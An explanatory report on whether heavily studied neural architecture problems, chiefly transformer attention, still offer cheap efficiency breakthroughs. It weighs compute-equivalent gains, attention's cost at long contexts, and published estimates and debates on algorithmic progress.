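# Do Heavily Studied Neural Architecture Problems Still Yield Cheap Breakthroughs, and How Close to Optimal Are Current Designs?

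## What "near-optimal" and "cheap" mean for a neural architecture

A neural network's architecture specifies which layers it has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. It doesn't include the network's size, the data it learns from or the optimiser that adjusts its parameters. Nearly all large language models use the transformer or a close relative of it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Researchers have tried to improve on it ever since, and much of that work aims to make it handle long inputs more efficiently. Whether such a heavily studied problem still has large, inexpensive improvements left to find depends a good deal on what "large", "inexpensive" and "improvement" mean.

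### The transformer layer, training compute and loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers with the same structure, then converts each final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

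Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the corresponding values. A causal mask excludes later tokens, so each prediction depends only on the text before it. A fourth matrix maps the average back into the main vector. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. One matrix expands the vector (to four times its width in the original design), a simple non-linear function transforms the result, and another matrix shrinks it back.

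A residual connection adds the input of each part to its output, so each part only has to compute a correction. Normalisation rescales the vectors, which keeps training stable. Most of this outline has survived. The modern baseline in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is a transformer with a simpler normalisation placed before each part, a gated feed-forward network and a newer way of marking token positions. Its layers still consist of attention followed by a feed-forward network.

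Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates this at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10²⁴ operations.

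### Compute-equivalent gain

A fall in loss is hard to judge by itself, so researchers convert it into a saving in compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If the new method is trained with compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to match its performance, the gain is C′ divided by C. With a gain of 2×, a training run of 10²⁴ operations matches a run of 2×10²⁴ operations using the old method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) applied an earlier form of this idea to computer vision and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

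Small differences in loss can be worth a lot of compute. In the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. Later fits give different exponents, but the compute needed to lower the loss by a few hundredths of a nat can still cost a lot of money. Improvements this small are hard to measure, because they have to exceed the noise floor, which is the spread in results among training runs that differ only in random seed.

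The gains from separate improvements also can't simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of well-known improvements one at a time, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7×. When they combined the same improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9×. So a change that gives 1.5× over a plain baseline may not give 1.5× in a model that already has other improvements. The gain may also grow or shrink with the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of compute.

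### Four conditions for "near-optimal"

Calling a design near-optimal means claiming that no achievable design is much better. That claim is definite only once someone specifies the set of designs being compared, the search budget, the hardware and the measure of success.

Whether a design is near-optimal depends most obviously on the set of designs it is compared with. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of transformers at a fixed number of parameters, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The usual shape therefore looks close to the best among choices of depth and width, although by the same paper's scaling law a 3% difference in loss corresponds to about a 1.8× difference in compute, which is larger than it sounds. But similar results within a small set of designs are little evidence about designs outside it. Before 2017 the leading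 language models were recurrent networks, in particular the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. A researcher who had found the best possible LSTM would still have missed the transformer, whose advantage Gundlach and colleagues put at 7.9× to 29× in small experiments, depending on the loss at which they made the comparison.

A search budget has to cover tuning as well as new ideas. Each architecture needs its own learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data, and bad settings can make a good design look poor. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. Yet they cite other work in which the right settings almost closed the gap between plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the usual optimiser, and they concede that "golden" settings might also shrink some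 of the differences they report. It took the field years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a rival might need similar effort before a comparison is fair, so losing after a week of tuning doesn't show that a new design is worse.

A design's efficiency depends partly on hardware, because a chip has several limits. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, lists arithmetic speed, the rate at which data moves, and total memory. Large matrix multiplications suit these chips because doubling the side of the matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data movement by only four. Another chapter, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, says this is a large part of why architectures built on matrix multiplication prevail. Counting operations alone can therefore give a misleading picture of efficiency. FlashAttention, which computes attention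 in small blocks, gives the same mathematical result as the standard method but avoids writing a large intermediate table to memory. The Stanford AI Lab reported that it ran 2 to 4 times faster with 10 to 20 times less memory. An unchanged design could therefore look wasteful before FlashAttention and sensible afterwards.

The best model by one measure may not be the best by another. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reviews work in which smaller models trained for longer are preferable to larger ones when many people use them, because each answer costs less. Davidson and colleagues give an extreme example from outside architecture. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further on human instructions and preferences, showed a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900× at following instructions but none on many standard language tests. Training loss, the usual measure for architectures, also does not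 measure stability or the cost of serving the model.

### Cheap to find, to confirm and to adopt

A cheap breakthrough here means a change that helps at least as much as doubling the compute, and that researchers can find and confirm for a small fraction of the cost of the training run it improves. The costs of finding, confirming and adopting such a change differ.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large open models, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model by current standards, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. These results suggest that discovery can take little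 compute, but the catalogue includes only ideas that made it into the two models, so it leaves out the compute spent on failed ones. It also doesn't show that each innovation in the less demanding half was worth a doubling of compute efficiency.

Confirmation usually takes more compute, since a good result in a tiny model may not carry over to a large one. It is feasible because loss follows regular power laws over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this lets researchers predict a large model's performance from small ones. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that records and compares architecture research, first compares designs by loss at a given amount of compute, then trains models of 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, plus 10 billion tokens of long inputs. By the six-operations rule, each such model takes about 10²¹ operations, a thousandth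 of a 10²⁴-operation run. That is cheap compared with the larger run, but far more than most individual researchers can spend on every idea.

A careful confirmation also tunes both the new design and the baseline. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) claims a gain of 1.74× for NCP-ArchPreview, an experimental language model, over OLMo-3, an existing open model. Its developers searched over training settings and the split between model size and data for each model and compute budget before comparing losses. The figure is the developers' own, and even if accurate, it is less than a doubling. Tuning at small scale is not enough when the gain itself depends on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) identifies a class of "compute-dependent" advances that help little, or even do harm, until the compute budget grows.

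Adopting an improvement can be nearly free or very expensive. FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention, so developers can use it in an existing model without retraining. A new kind of layer normally requires training a new model from the start and writing new low-level code for the chips. An improvement may also add a running cost, which Davidson and colleagues count separately from the one-time cost. The two can differ widely. For example, asking a model to reason step by step requires no training but makes each answer about ten times as expensive.

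### What attention costs

Dense attention compares every token with every earlier one, so an input of n tokens needs roughly n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. Many researchers have therefore looked for subquadratic attention, which is any replacement whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the input length. Complexity theory limits what such a replacement can do. How much it can save depends on how much computation the rest of the layer needs.

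In one layer of width d = 8,192, the four attention matrices hold 4d² parameters and the feed-forward network holds 8d². Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 24d² operations, or about 1.6 billion. Attention also matches each token's query against the keys of earlier tokens, which takes about 2d operations per key, and adds in the corresponding values, which takes another 2d each. In a sequence of n tokens, a token has on average n/2 tokens before it, so these steps take 4d × n/2 = 2nd operations per token. The two counts are equal when 2nd = 24d², that is, at n = 12d, or about 98,000 tokens.

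| Input length (tokens) | Attention operations per token | Attention's share of the layer | Saving in arithmetic if attention were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.13 billion | 8% | 1.08× |
| 32,768 | 0.54 billion | 25% | 1.33× |
| 98,304 | 1.6 billion | 50% | 2× |
| 1,000,000 | 16 billion | 91% | 11× |

Below about 98,000 tokens, even an attention mechanism that required no computation would cut the layer's arithmetic by less than half. To double efficiency, it would also have to improve the model's predictions. At a million tokens, the potential saving is large.

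Kaplan and colleagues used the same 12d threshold to justify leaving attention's comparisons out of their compute estimates, since their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time. The threshold also fits a much larger model, Llama 3 405B, which has a width of 16,384. For a million-token input, *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) counts 4.1×10¹⁸ operations for attention and 8.1×10¹⁷ for the dense matrices. The ratio is 5.1, the same as a million divided by 12d.

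Other sources give different crossover points, mostly because they count differently. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies the treatment of attention as the most important discrepancy among the common formulas. The formula in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) counts the half of the comparisons that the causal mask discards, which lowers the crossover to 6d. *How To Scale Your Model* also counts that half but assumes a larger, gated feed-forward network, which gives 8d. Counting only the useful comparisons with the gated network would give 16d. For a width of 8,192, these estimates range from about 49,000 to 131,000 tokens. Narrow models reach the crossover at much shorter context lengths, and in the small models of *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), training cost already rose noticeably beyond 8,000 tokens.

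Counting arithmetic operations leaves out memory, which often matters more once a model is deployed. A transformer writes its answer one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The system keeps these in memory, as the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the cache takes 8 GiB for an input of about 8,000 tokens, in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, at one byte per number. At 98,304 tokens, the same model would need 96 GiB for a single conversation, more than the 80 GB on an H100 chip.

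The cache grows in proportion to the input length, not to its square, but the chip has to read all of it again for every new token. Serving many users together lets them share each load of the model's parameters, but it does not help in the same way with the cache. The cache grows with the number of users as well as with length, as the chip company MatX notes, so memory bandwidth can become the bottleneck. A common remedy is to let several query heads (parallel copies of the attention comparison, each on a shorter vector) share one set of keys and values. A design that shrinks the cache can therefore be worthwhile when serving inputs of 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, even though the table above shows little to gain in arithmetic at those lengths.

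There are three competing positions on whether cheap breakthroughs are still possible. The pessimistic one is that the cheap gains are mostly gone, because years of work have left only small improvements to a layer already close to the best that an affordable search can find. The optimistic one is that large gains remain, because researchers have explored a narrow set of designs and processing long inputs still takes resources that a better design could save. The third is that large gains remain but appear only at large scale, so the inexpensive experiments that researchers rely on would tend to miss them.

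## The case that the cheap gains are mostly gone

### The selection argument

A change that doubles training efficiency cuts the cost of a $100 million training run to $50 million. Suppose a proper test of a new idea takes a thousandth of the run's compute, the ratio between an ArchSpace trial and a 10²⁴-operation run. Each test then costs $100,000, and the saving from one success pays for 500 tests. Several large companies have this incentive, and academics have their own reasons to look. If some type of idea succeeded more often than about once in 500 tests, companies would fund more tests until researchers had used up the good ideas. Salaries raise that threshold, and the chance to reuse an improvement in later runs lowers it. On this view, better designs may still exist, but they must be expensive to find, or so rare among plausible ideas that looking for them barely pays.

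A general form of this view is that people working on a machine-learning task quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing it with the data and hardware they have. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly get near the state of the art in three years. The opposing school expects a very large number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to discover and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards Christiano's side but exempts paradigm shifts, in which people try something different rather than make the same approach more efficient. A replacement for dense attention could count as either a paradigm shift or an efficiency improvement.

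Record statistics make the argument more precise. Suppose researchers have tried n designs, and the quality of each is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, with no ties. If they try one more, each of the n + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest one sets a record is 1/(n + 1). After 1,000 designs, that chance is about 0.1%.

Under this rule, records can still arrive steadily as long as effort keeps growing. The expected number of records in n tries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly like the logarithm of n. The first 1,000 tries produce about 7.5 records, and the next 9,000 produce about 2.3 more. Each further tenfold increase in the number of tries adds about another 2.3, so the average number of tries per new record keeps rising.

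The size of the records depends on the upper tail of the distribution. If the logarithm of the gain has an exponential tail with mean m, then after n tries the next one beats the record by a factor of at least g with probability g^(−1/m)/(n+1). With m = 0.1, designs that exceed a given threshold do so by about 10% on average, and after 1,000 tries the chance that the next one doubles the record is about one in a million. With m = 0.5, that chance is about one in 4,000. The symmetry argument doesn't show which value of m is right.

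Data on actual records suggest that the tail is fairly thin. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 world records for finishing computer games quickly and 1,552 record results on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. In both datasets, improvements shrank as records accumulated. For machine learning, they fitted a power law with an exponent of −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement about a quarter the size of the first, measured in the log-odds of the error rate. With an exponential tail, improvements would stay the same size on average.

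The benchmark series are short, though (the longest has 13 improvements), and Erdil and Sevilla couldn't tell from the data whether improvements shrink exponentially or as a power law. The benchmark gains also come from more data and compute as well as better architectures. A few of the game records switch suddenly from slow to fast progress, which the model isn't designed to predict. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large improvements in machine learning are unlikely but that their data can't rule them out.

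### Where the 1/(n+1) rule fails

The rule assumes independent tries, but most transformer papers start from the same layer and change one part of it. If 10,000 published designs contained only 50 distinct ideas, a new idea would have about a 2% chance of setting a record, instead of 0.01%, and another variation on an old idea would have almost no chance. Counting papers therefore underestimates the chances of unusual designs and overestimates those of familiar ones.

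The rule also assumes that the distribution stays fixed. New chips, longer inputs and better software tools all change which designs work well. The old tries would still count if someone repeated them under the new conditions, but few people retest designs that have already lost. But gains of this kind may not accumulate. Byrnes describes the work of fitting a model to particular hardware as never-ending but limited in what it can gain, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Figures from a commenter on his post support this. Megatron-LM used 30% of its chip's peak speed in 2019, and Llama 4 used 39% in 2025, on 32,000 much faster chips. Engineers had to find many improvements just to keep utilisation from falling as the clusters grew.

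The rule can also fail because of secrecy, since companies may not publish everything they discover. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. If so, an outsider who finds a 2× multiplier may be rediscovering something a company already knows. Cheap gains would then remain for outsiders but not for the companies.

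Secret methods are hard to tell apart from better data. The same commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter saw this as evidence of a large algorithmic advantage, but Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books.

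Finally, n may include good ideas that researchers wrongly rejected because they didn't test them properly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on Canon layers, small additions that mix information between neighbouring tokens. Most of their benefits in ordinary pretraining "were invisible at academic scale" and appeared only in larger runs, of up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

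The selection argument fails most clearly on how to divide compute between model size and data. The 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues favoured models that were too large for their data. Chinchilla scaling, named after the model that demonstrated it, corrected the rule in 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that this correction cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at frontier scale. The best-funded teams in the field had missed a gain of that size for two years. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that exposing it took an expensive series of runs. The discovery therefore wasn't cheap, and it didn't change the architecture.

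### How much past progress came from architecture

The selection argument predicts that architecture research since the transformer should have produced only modest gains. Reports of rapid algorithmic progress seem to contradict this, but much of that progress may have come from elsewhere. Byrnes divides it into five kinds:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, including architecture and the optimiser
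- methods that make long inputs practical
- optimisations for particular hardware and training set-ups
- better data, including distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one
- changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training a model to reason at length before answering

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, beyond a well-tuned transformer. He allows 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as gated feed-forward networks, account for less than 1.5× together, and everything they didn't test accounts for about 2× combined. Only mixture-of-experts reaches 2× by itself by this estimate, so eight years of work produced perhaps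 one architecture change large enough to count as a breakthrough here, however hard it was to find.

These are rough guesses by a self-described non-expert, who raised the total from 3–5× to 10× after readers objected. One reader pointed out that the experiments had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40, and listed about 15 untested ones, including Muon, an optimiser the reader put at about 2×. One of the experimenters replied that they had covered only the period to mid-2023. Small gains can add up, and 40 separate 5% improvements would compound to 7×. But gains from separate changes overlap, as the combined experiments of Gundlach and colleagues showed, and a long list of 5% gains is roughly what pessimists would expect.

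Byrnes checked his estimates against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He splits this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from better data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so the exercise shows that his account is possible but doesn't measure any of its parts.

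The claim that data matters most goes back to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), in which Millidge argued from experience in the field. He lists a few minor architectural improvements from recent years, such as finer-grained experts and normalising the queries and keys in attention, and thinks better data had a far larger effect. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, although this also depends on having the right data.

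Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0× as much compute. Moving from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 recipe (OLMo-2) was equivalent to 3.7×. That is less than two doublings in six years, and it includes gains from the optimiser and learning-rate schedule as well as the architecture.

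Multiplying the two gains gives 44×, which is too high. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. The gain credited to data also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older web text used in 2019, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A benchmark of programming problems might well have favoured different data.

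Patel and Han also warn that their experiment may undervalue architecture. Their largest compute budget is a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁴-operation run, and the gains from better data may shrink in larger models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. They think model research has contributed mainly by preventing instability and controlling memory use, which makes larger runs possible. A comparison among small models that all train successfully doesn't measure that contribution.

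The most serious omission for judging attention is long inputs. Patel and Han trained every model on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and their measure excludes savings in the KV cache. Byrnes puts the methods that make long inputs practical in a separate category and says he can't quantify it. One example is multi-query attention (2019), the most extreme way of sharing keys and values among query heads. It saved a great deal of memory but lowered quality, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. The evidence that architecture has contributed little therefore comes almost entirely from short inputs, where attention is a small part of the computation.

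### What the yearly rates measure

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.2× to 60× a year. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Period | Measure of performance | What the gain includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes | 1.24× | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | Architecture, optimiser, settings |
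| Byrnes, core algorithm | About 1.3× | Since 2018 | None (an informal estimate) | Architecture, optimiser, tokeniser |
| Patel and Han, data | 1.51× | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | Selection and filtering of web text |
| Ho and colleagues | About 2.8× | 2012–2023 | Prediction of fixed texts | All pretraining changes, including the move to transformers |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16–60× | 2023–2025 | An index of benchmarks | Pretraining, data, distillation and post-training |

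Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models, letting each parameter and training token count for more every year. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months (a gain of 1.8× to 5.3× a year). They measured performance by how well models predict a fixed set of texts. Better training data probably helps less with that than with benchmarks, so data is a weaker explanation for this rate than for the faster ones.

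A better explanation is that the fit uses the same rate of progress for training runs of every size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with run size, so scaling up appears as progress in the fit even if nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the roughly 22,000× total gain implied by that rate for 2012 to 2023 may come from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale in this way.

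MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. For each of a series of scores on the index, it found the models that reached that score with the least training compute and fitted a line through them. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16× a year, and a weighted average gives about 60×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

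Matching an existing model can take much less compute than creating the first one, because a developer can train on the stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the training compute. Both models are transformers, so the saving didn't come from a better kind of layer.

Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Including their uncertainty, the estimates ranged from 1.1× to 300× a year, and his own guess was about 10×. He notes that 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. He thinks better data and changes that help at large scale both matter, but he isn't sure they explain the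 whole gap, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

Amodei's guess of about 4× a year may involve double counting. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and it then restores utilisation with better software. The company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips would count the same improvement twice by including that gain.

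The fast rates are therefore poor evidence of frequent architecture breakthroughs. Architecture's low contribution suggests that the kind of search researchers have been doing seldom finds a doubling. It doesn't prove that the possibilities have run out, because researchers may have searched too narrow a set of designs or run tests too small to identify the good ones.

### How often long-studied measures jump

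The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often mature fields advance suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, examined 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps. Its researchers compared each new data point with the level expected from the earlier trend and converted the difference into years of progress. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, they counted a jump of 95 years, because the same rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate.

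Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. The group of eight "technical features", basic physical quantities such as light intensity, may be the closest match to an efficiency measure. Four of these had a jump of at least ten years, and three had one of at least a hundred. On average across all the trends, 1.4% of new data points were jumps of at least a hundred years that also stood out clearly from what came before.

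These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary trend jumps, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions, many of which came from questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). A sample of eight technical measures is also too small to give a reliable rate.

The study's threshold is also so high that it would miss most changes that count as breakthroughs in this report's sense. At the 1.24× a year that Patel and Han measured for training recipes, a doubling of efficiency is only about three years of progress, and a ten-year jump would be a gain of almost 9×. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a ten-year jump would be a gain of more than 30,000×. Even AlexNet, whose success in 2012 turned computer vision towards neural networks, didn't count as a ten-year jump in image recognition. The rarity of hundred-year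 jumps is therefore weak evidence about how often to expect a doubling.

Superconductors show that a long-studied measure can jump. Superconductivity was discovered in 1911, and for the next 75 years the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose slowly. Physicists thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit in 1986, and a related one that worked above 90 kelvin the following year. Earlier work had concentrated on metals and alloys, so decades of small gains there were weak evidence about ceramics. Chess programs and particle accelerators, by contrast, improved smoothly throughout.

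The pessimistic view needs evidence that jumps become rarer as more people work on a problem. Grace lists whether this happens among the questions the project had not answered.

Other algorithms are a closer comparison. Ho and colleagues review a study of more than 100 algorithm families, many of which stagnated while others improved enormously. They also cite work on solvers for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation problem with many industrial uses. Although the field was already mature, better algorithms made these solvers about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020. That is an average of 1.2× a year, close to the rate Patel and Han found for training recipes.

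## The case that large gains remain

The optimistic position accepts most of the evidence for small gains, but holds that it applies only to designs close to the transformer.

### Why near-equal designs can leave room for a better one

In an online discussion of whether anything could far surpass the transformer, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who argued early that larger models would keep improving, was "quite certain that hugely superior architectures exist", with both better exponents and better constants. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), however, Gwern expected the choice of architecture to matter less and less because "it all washes out at scale". Gwern also doubted that attention would last, since networks built only from feed-forward layers (MLPs) were catching up with transformers.

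Those two terms describe how loss falls as compute grows. For a given architecture, the reducible loss (the part that more compute can remove) is roughly K × C^(−γ), where C is training compute. A better constant is a smaller K, and it gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every budget. With γ = 0.154, which follows from the Chinchilla scaling law, cutting K by 10% lowers loss about as much as doubling compute. A better exponent is a larger γ, and its benefit grows with the budget. Raising γ from 0.154 to 0.170 gives no gain at the budget where the two curves cross, but is equivalent to using about 4× the compute at a budget a million times larger. Gwern expects better designs of both kinds, but is less sure that any one design is far ahead in both respects.

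Gwern argues that existing designs perform alike because they are all large stacks of simple layers. Each has built-in assumptions about its data (a convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related), but a big enough model can learn whatever its structure leaves out. The main requirement is that signals and training corrections pass through many layers without exploding or dying out. Gwern thinks the differences fade at a scale that budgets of millions to billions of dollars can reach. Deep stacks of fully connected layers became competitive once researchers added normalisation. GANs, a family of image generators that researchers had dropped for three or four years as unstable, worked once somebody scaled them up.

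Gwern's two claims are compatible, since the near-equality is among architectures that people have built and the superior ones are among those that nobody has built. The first claim still weakens the second a little. Convolutional, recurrent, feed-forward and attention-based networks differ a good deal, and if they all perform about equally, the simplest guess is that the next family will too. For Gwern to be right, the better designs must differ more from these families than the families differ from each other. Gwern expects meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, to find them, and dismissed the automated architecture search of earlier years as "a waste of compute" compared with enlarging a standard model. Someone can therefore believe that large gains remain without expecting them to take little compute to find.

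Gwern's forecast about MLPs has not come true so far. In a later note in the same essay, Gwern still calls it plausible but concedes that these networks "have remained distinctly inferior". The essay's better evidence is its record of surprises. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, appeared unexpectedly in June 2020 and soon dominated image generation, and Gwern hasn't seen anyone explain, even in hindsight, why people should have expected it. But diffusion is more a new way of generating images than a new kind of layer, so it is better evidence for occasional paradigm shifts than for better architectures for the same task.

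### The dispute over LSTMs and transformers

The optimists' best precedent is the transformer. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano debated by text chat how often advances like it should happen. Christiano defined an innovation as an advance that takes little work compared with what has already been spent on the problem. He thought such advances shrink as a field grows, and that within a few years he would be very surprised by one worth a fourfold increase in compute. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's. He was confident that many such ideas existed, but less confident that anyone was paying researchers to look for them.

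Christiano initially doubted that the transformer's gain had reached 4×. He was surprised when he read the translation results in the original paper as showing a gain of about 100× for English to German and 10× for English to French. Yudkowsky advised him to have someone check this reading, even though it helped Yudkowsky's own case. A commenter did so using the paper's table of results and got answers ranging from no speed-up to more than 300×, depending on the method of calculation. Every method had obvious problems and gave very different results for the two languages, so the original paper is poor evidence for any particular figure.

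Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how big an intellectual step the transformer was. Researchers had already been adding attention to LSTMs, so Christiano described the transformer as what remains after taking the LSTM out. He saw deep learning as an accumulation of modest ideas from different places, such as residual connections, normalisation and better starting values for the parameters. Yudkowsky thought the biggest idea was an earlier one, a way to stop signals from exploding or dying out in deep networks. He conceded that it took time to pay off and needed many smaller inventions to support it.

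Christiano had also said he would be surprised if a single change made a method scale when it hadn't before. A commenter objected that the transformer had done this. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because larger ones gained so little. The commenter argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen it fail, and left the field to stagnate. Christiano answered that nobody can observe this alternative history. He suspected that a world without anything like the transformer was implausible, since attention was already popular.

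Another reader pointed out that the commenter had previously expected most differences between architectures to vanish at large scale. The two views are consistent only if the LSTM failed the basic requirement of passing signals well. That may be true, but one could make the same exception for any design that turns out not to scale, which makes the earlier view hard to test.

If Christiano is right that the transformer was a small step, it looks even more like a cheap breakthrough. In later small-scale experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was at least 7.9×, well above his 4× threshold, although its advantage over an LSTM with attention may be smaller. But the transformer is an old precedent, and Christiano's forecast was about later, more crowded years. That forecast has held up fairly well in published work. Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that mixture-of-experts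 is the only later architecture change to reach even 2×.

### Has the transformer already improved a thousandfold?

*A path to human autonomy*, a LessWrong essay from late 2024, put the combined effect of incremental improvements to transformers at around 1,000×. It called a further millionfold gain plausible as a worst case to prepare for, if AI systems begin to speed up the research. The essay argues that nobody expects new low-level code to make a chip a million times faster, because engineers know how close the chip already runs to its physical capacity, but that no similar limit is known for learning algorithms. Scaling laws don't supply one, since each describes a single algorithm. The lack of a known limit is a fair objection to claims that current designs are close to it, but it isn't evidence that large gains remain.

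Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum, rejected the 1,000× figure and estimated 5× to 20×. He took his lower bound from a published comparison between the original transformer and a modernised one. The essay's author responded by listing improvements including data filtering, gated feed-forward networks, FlashAttention, new optimisers, low-precision training, better use of many chips in parallel, and several forms of mixture-of-experts. Nesov objected that half of these don't reduce the compute needed to predict text equally well, and the author replied that they do reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

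Nesov also offered a practical test. Training Llama 3 405B took about 4×10²⁵ operations, and its modernised transformer design is about 5× more compute-efficient than the original. If the known improvements came to 1,000×, the remaining 200× should let someone match Llama with 2×10²³ operations. That would take about six weeks on 128 H100 chips and cost about $300,000. No such model existed, although several capable teams with limited compute had strong reasons to build one.

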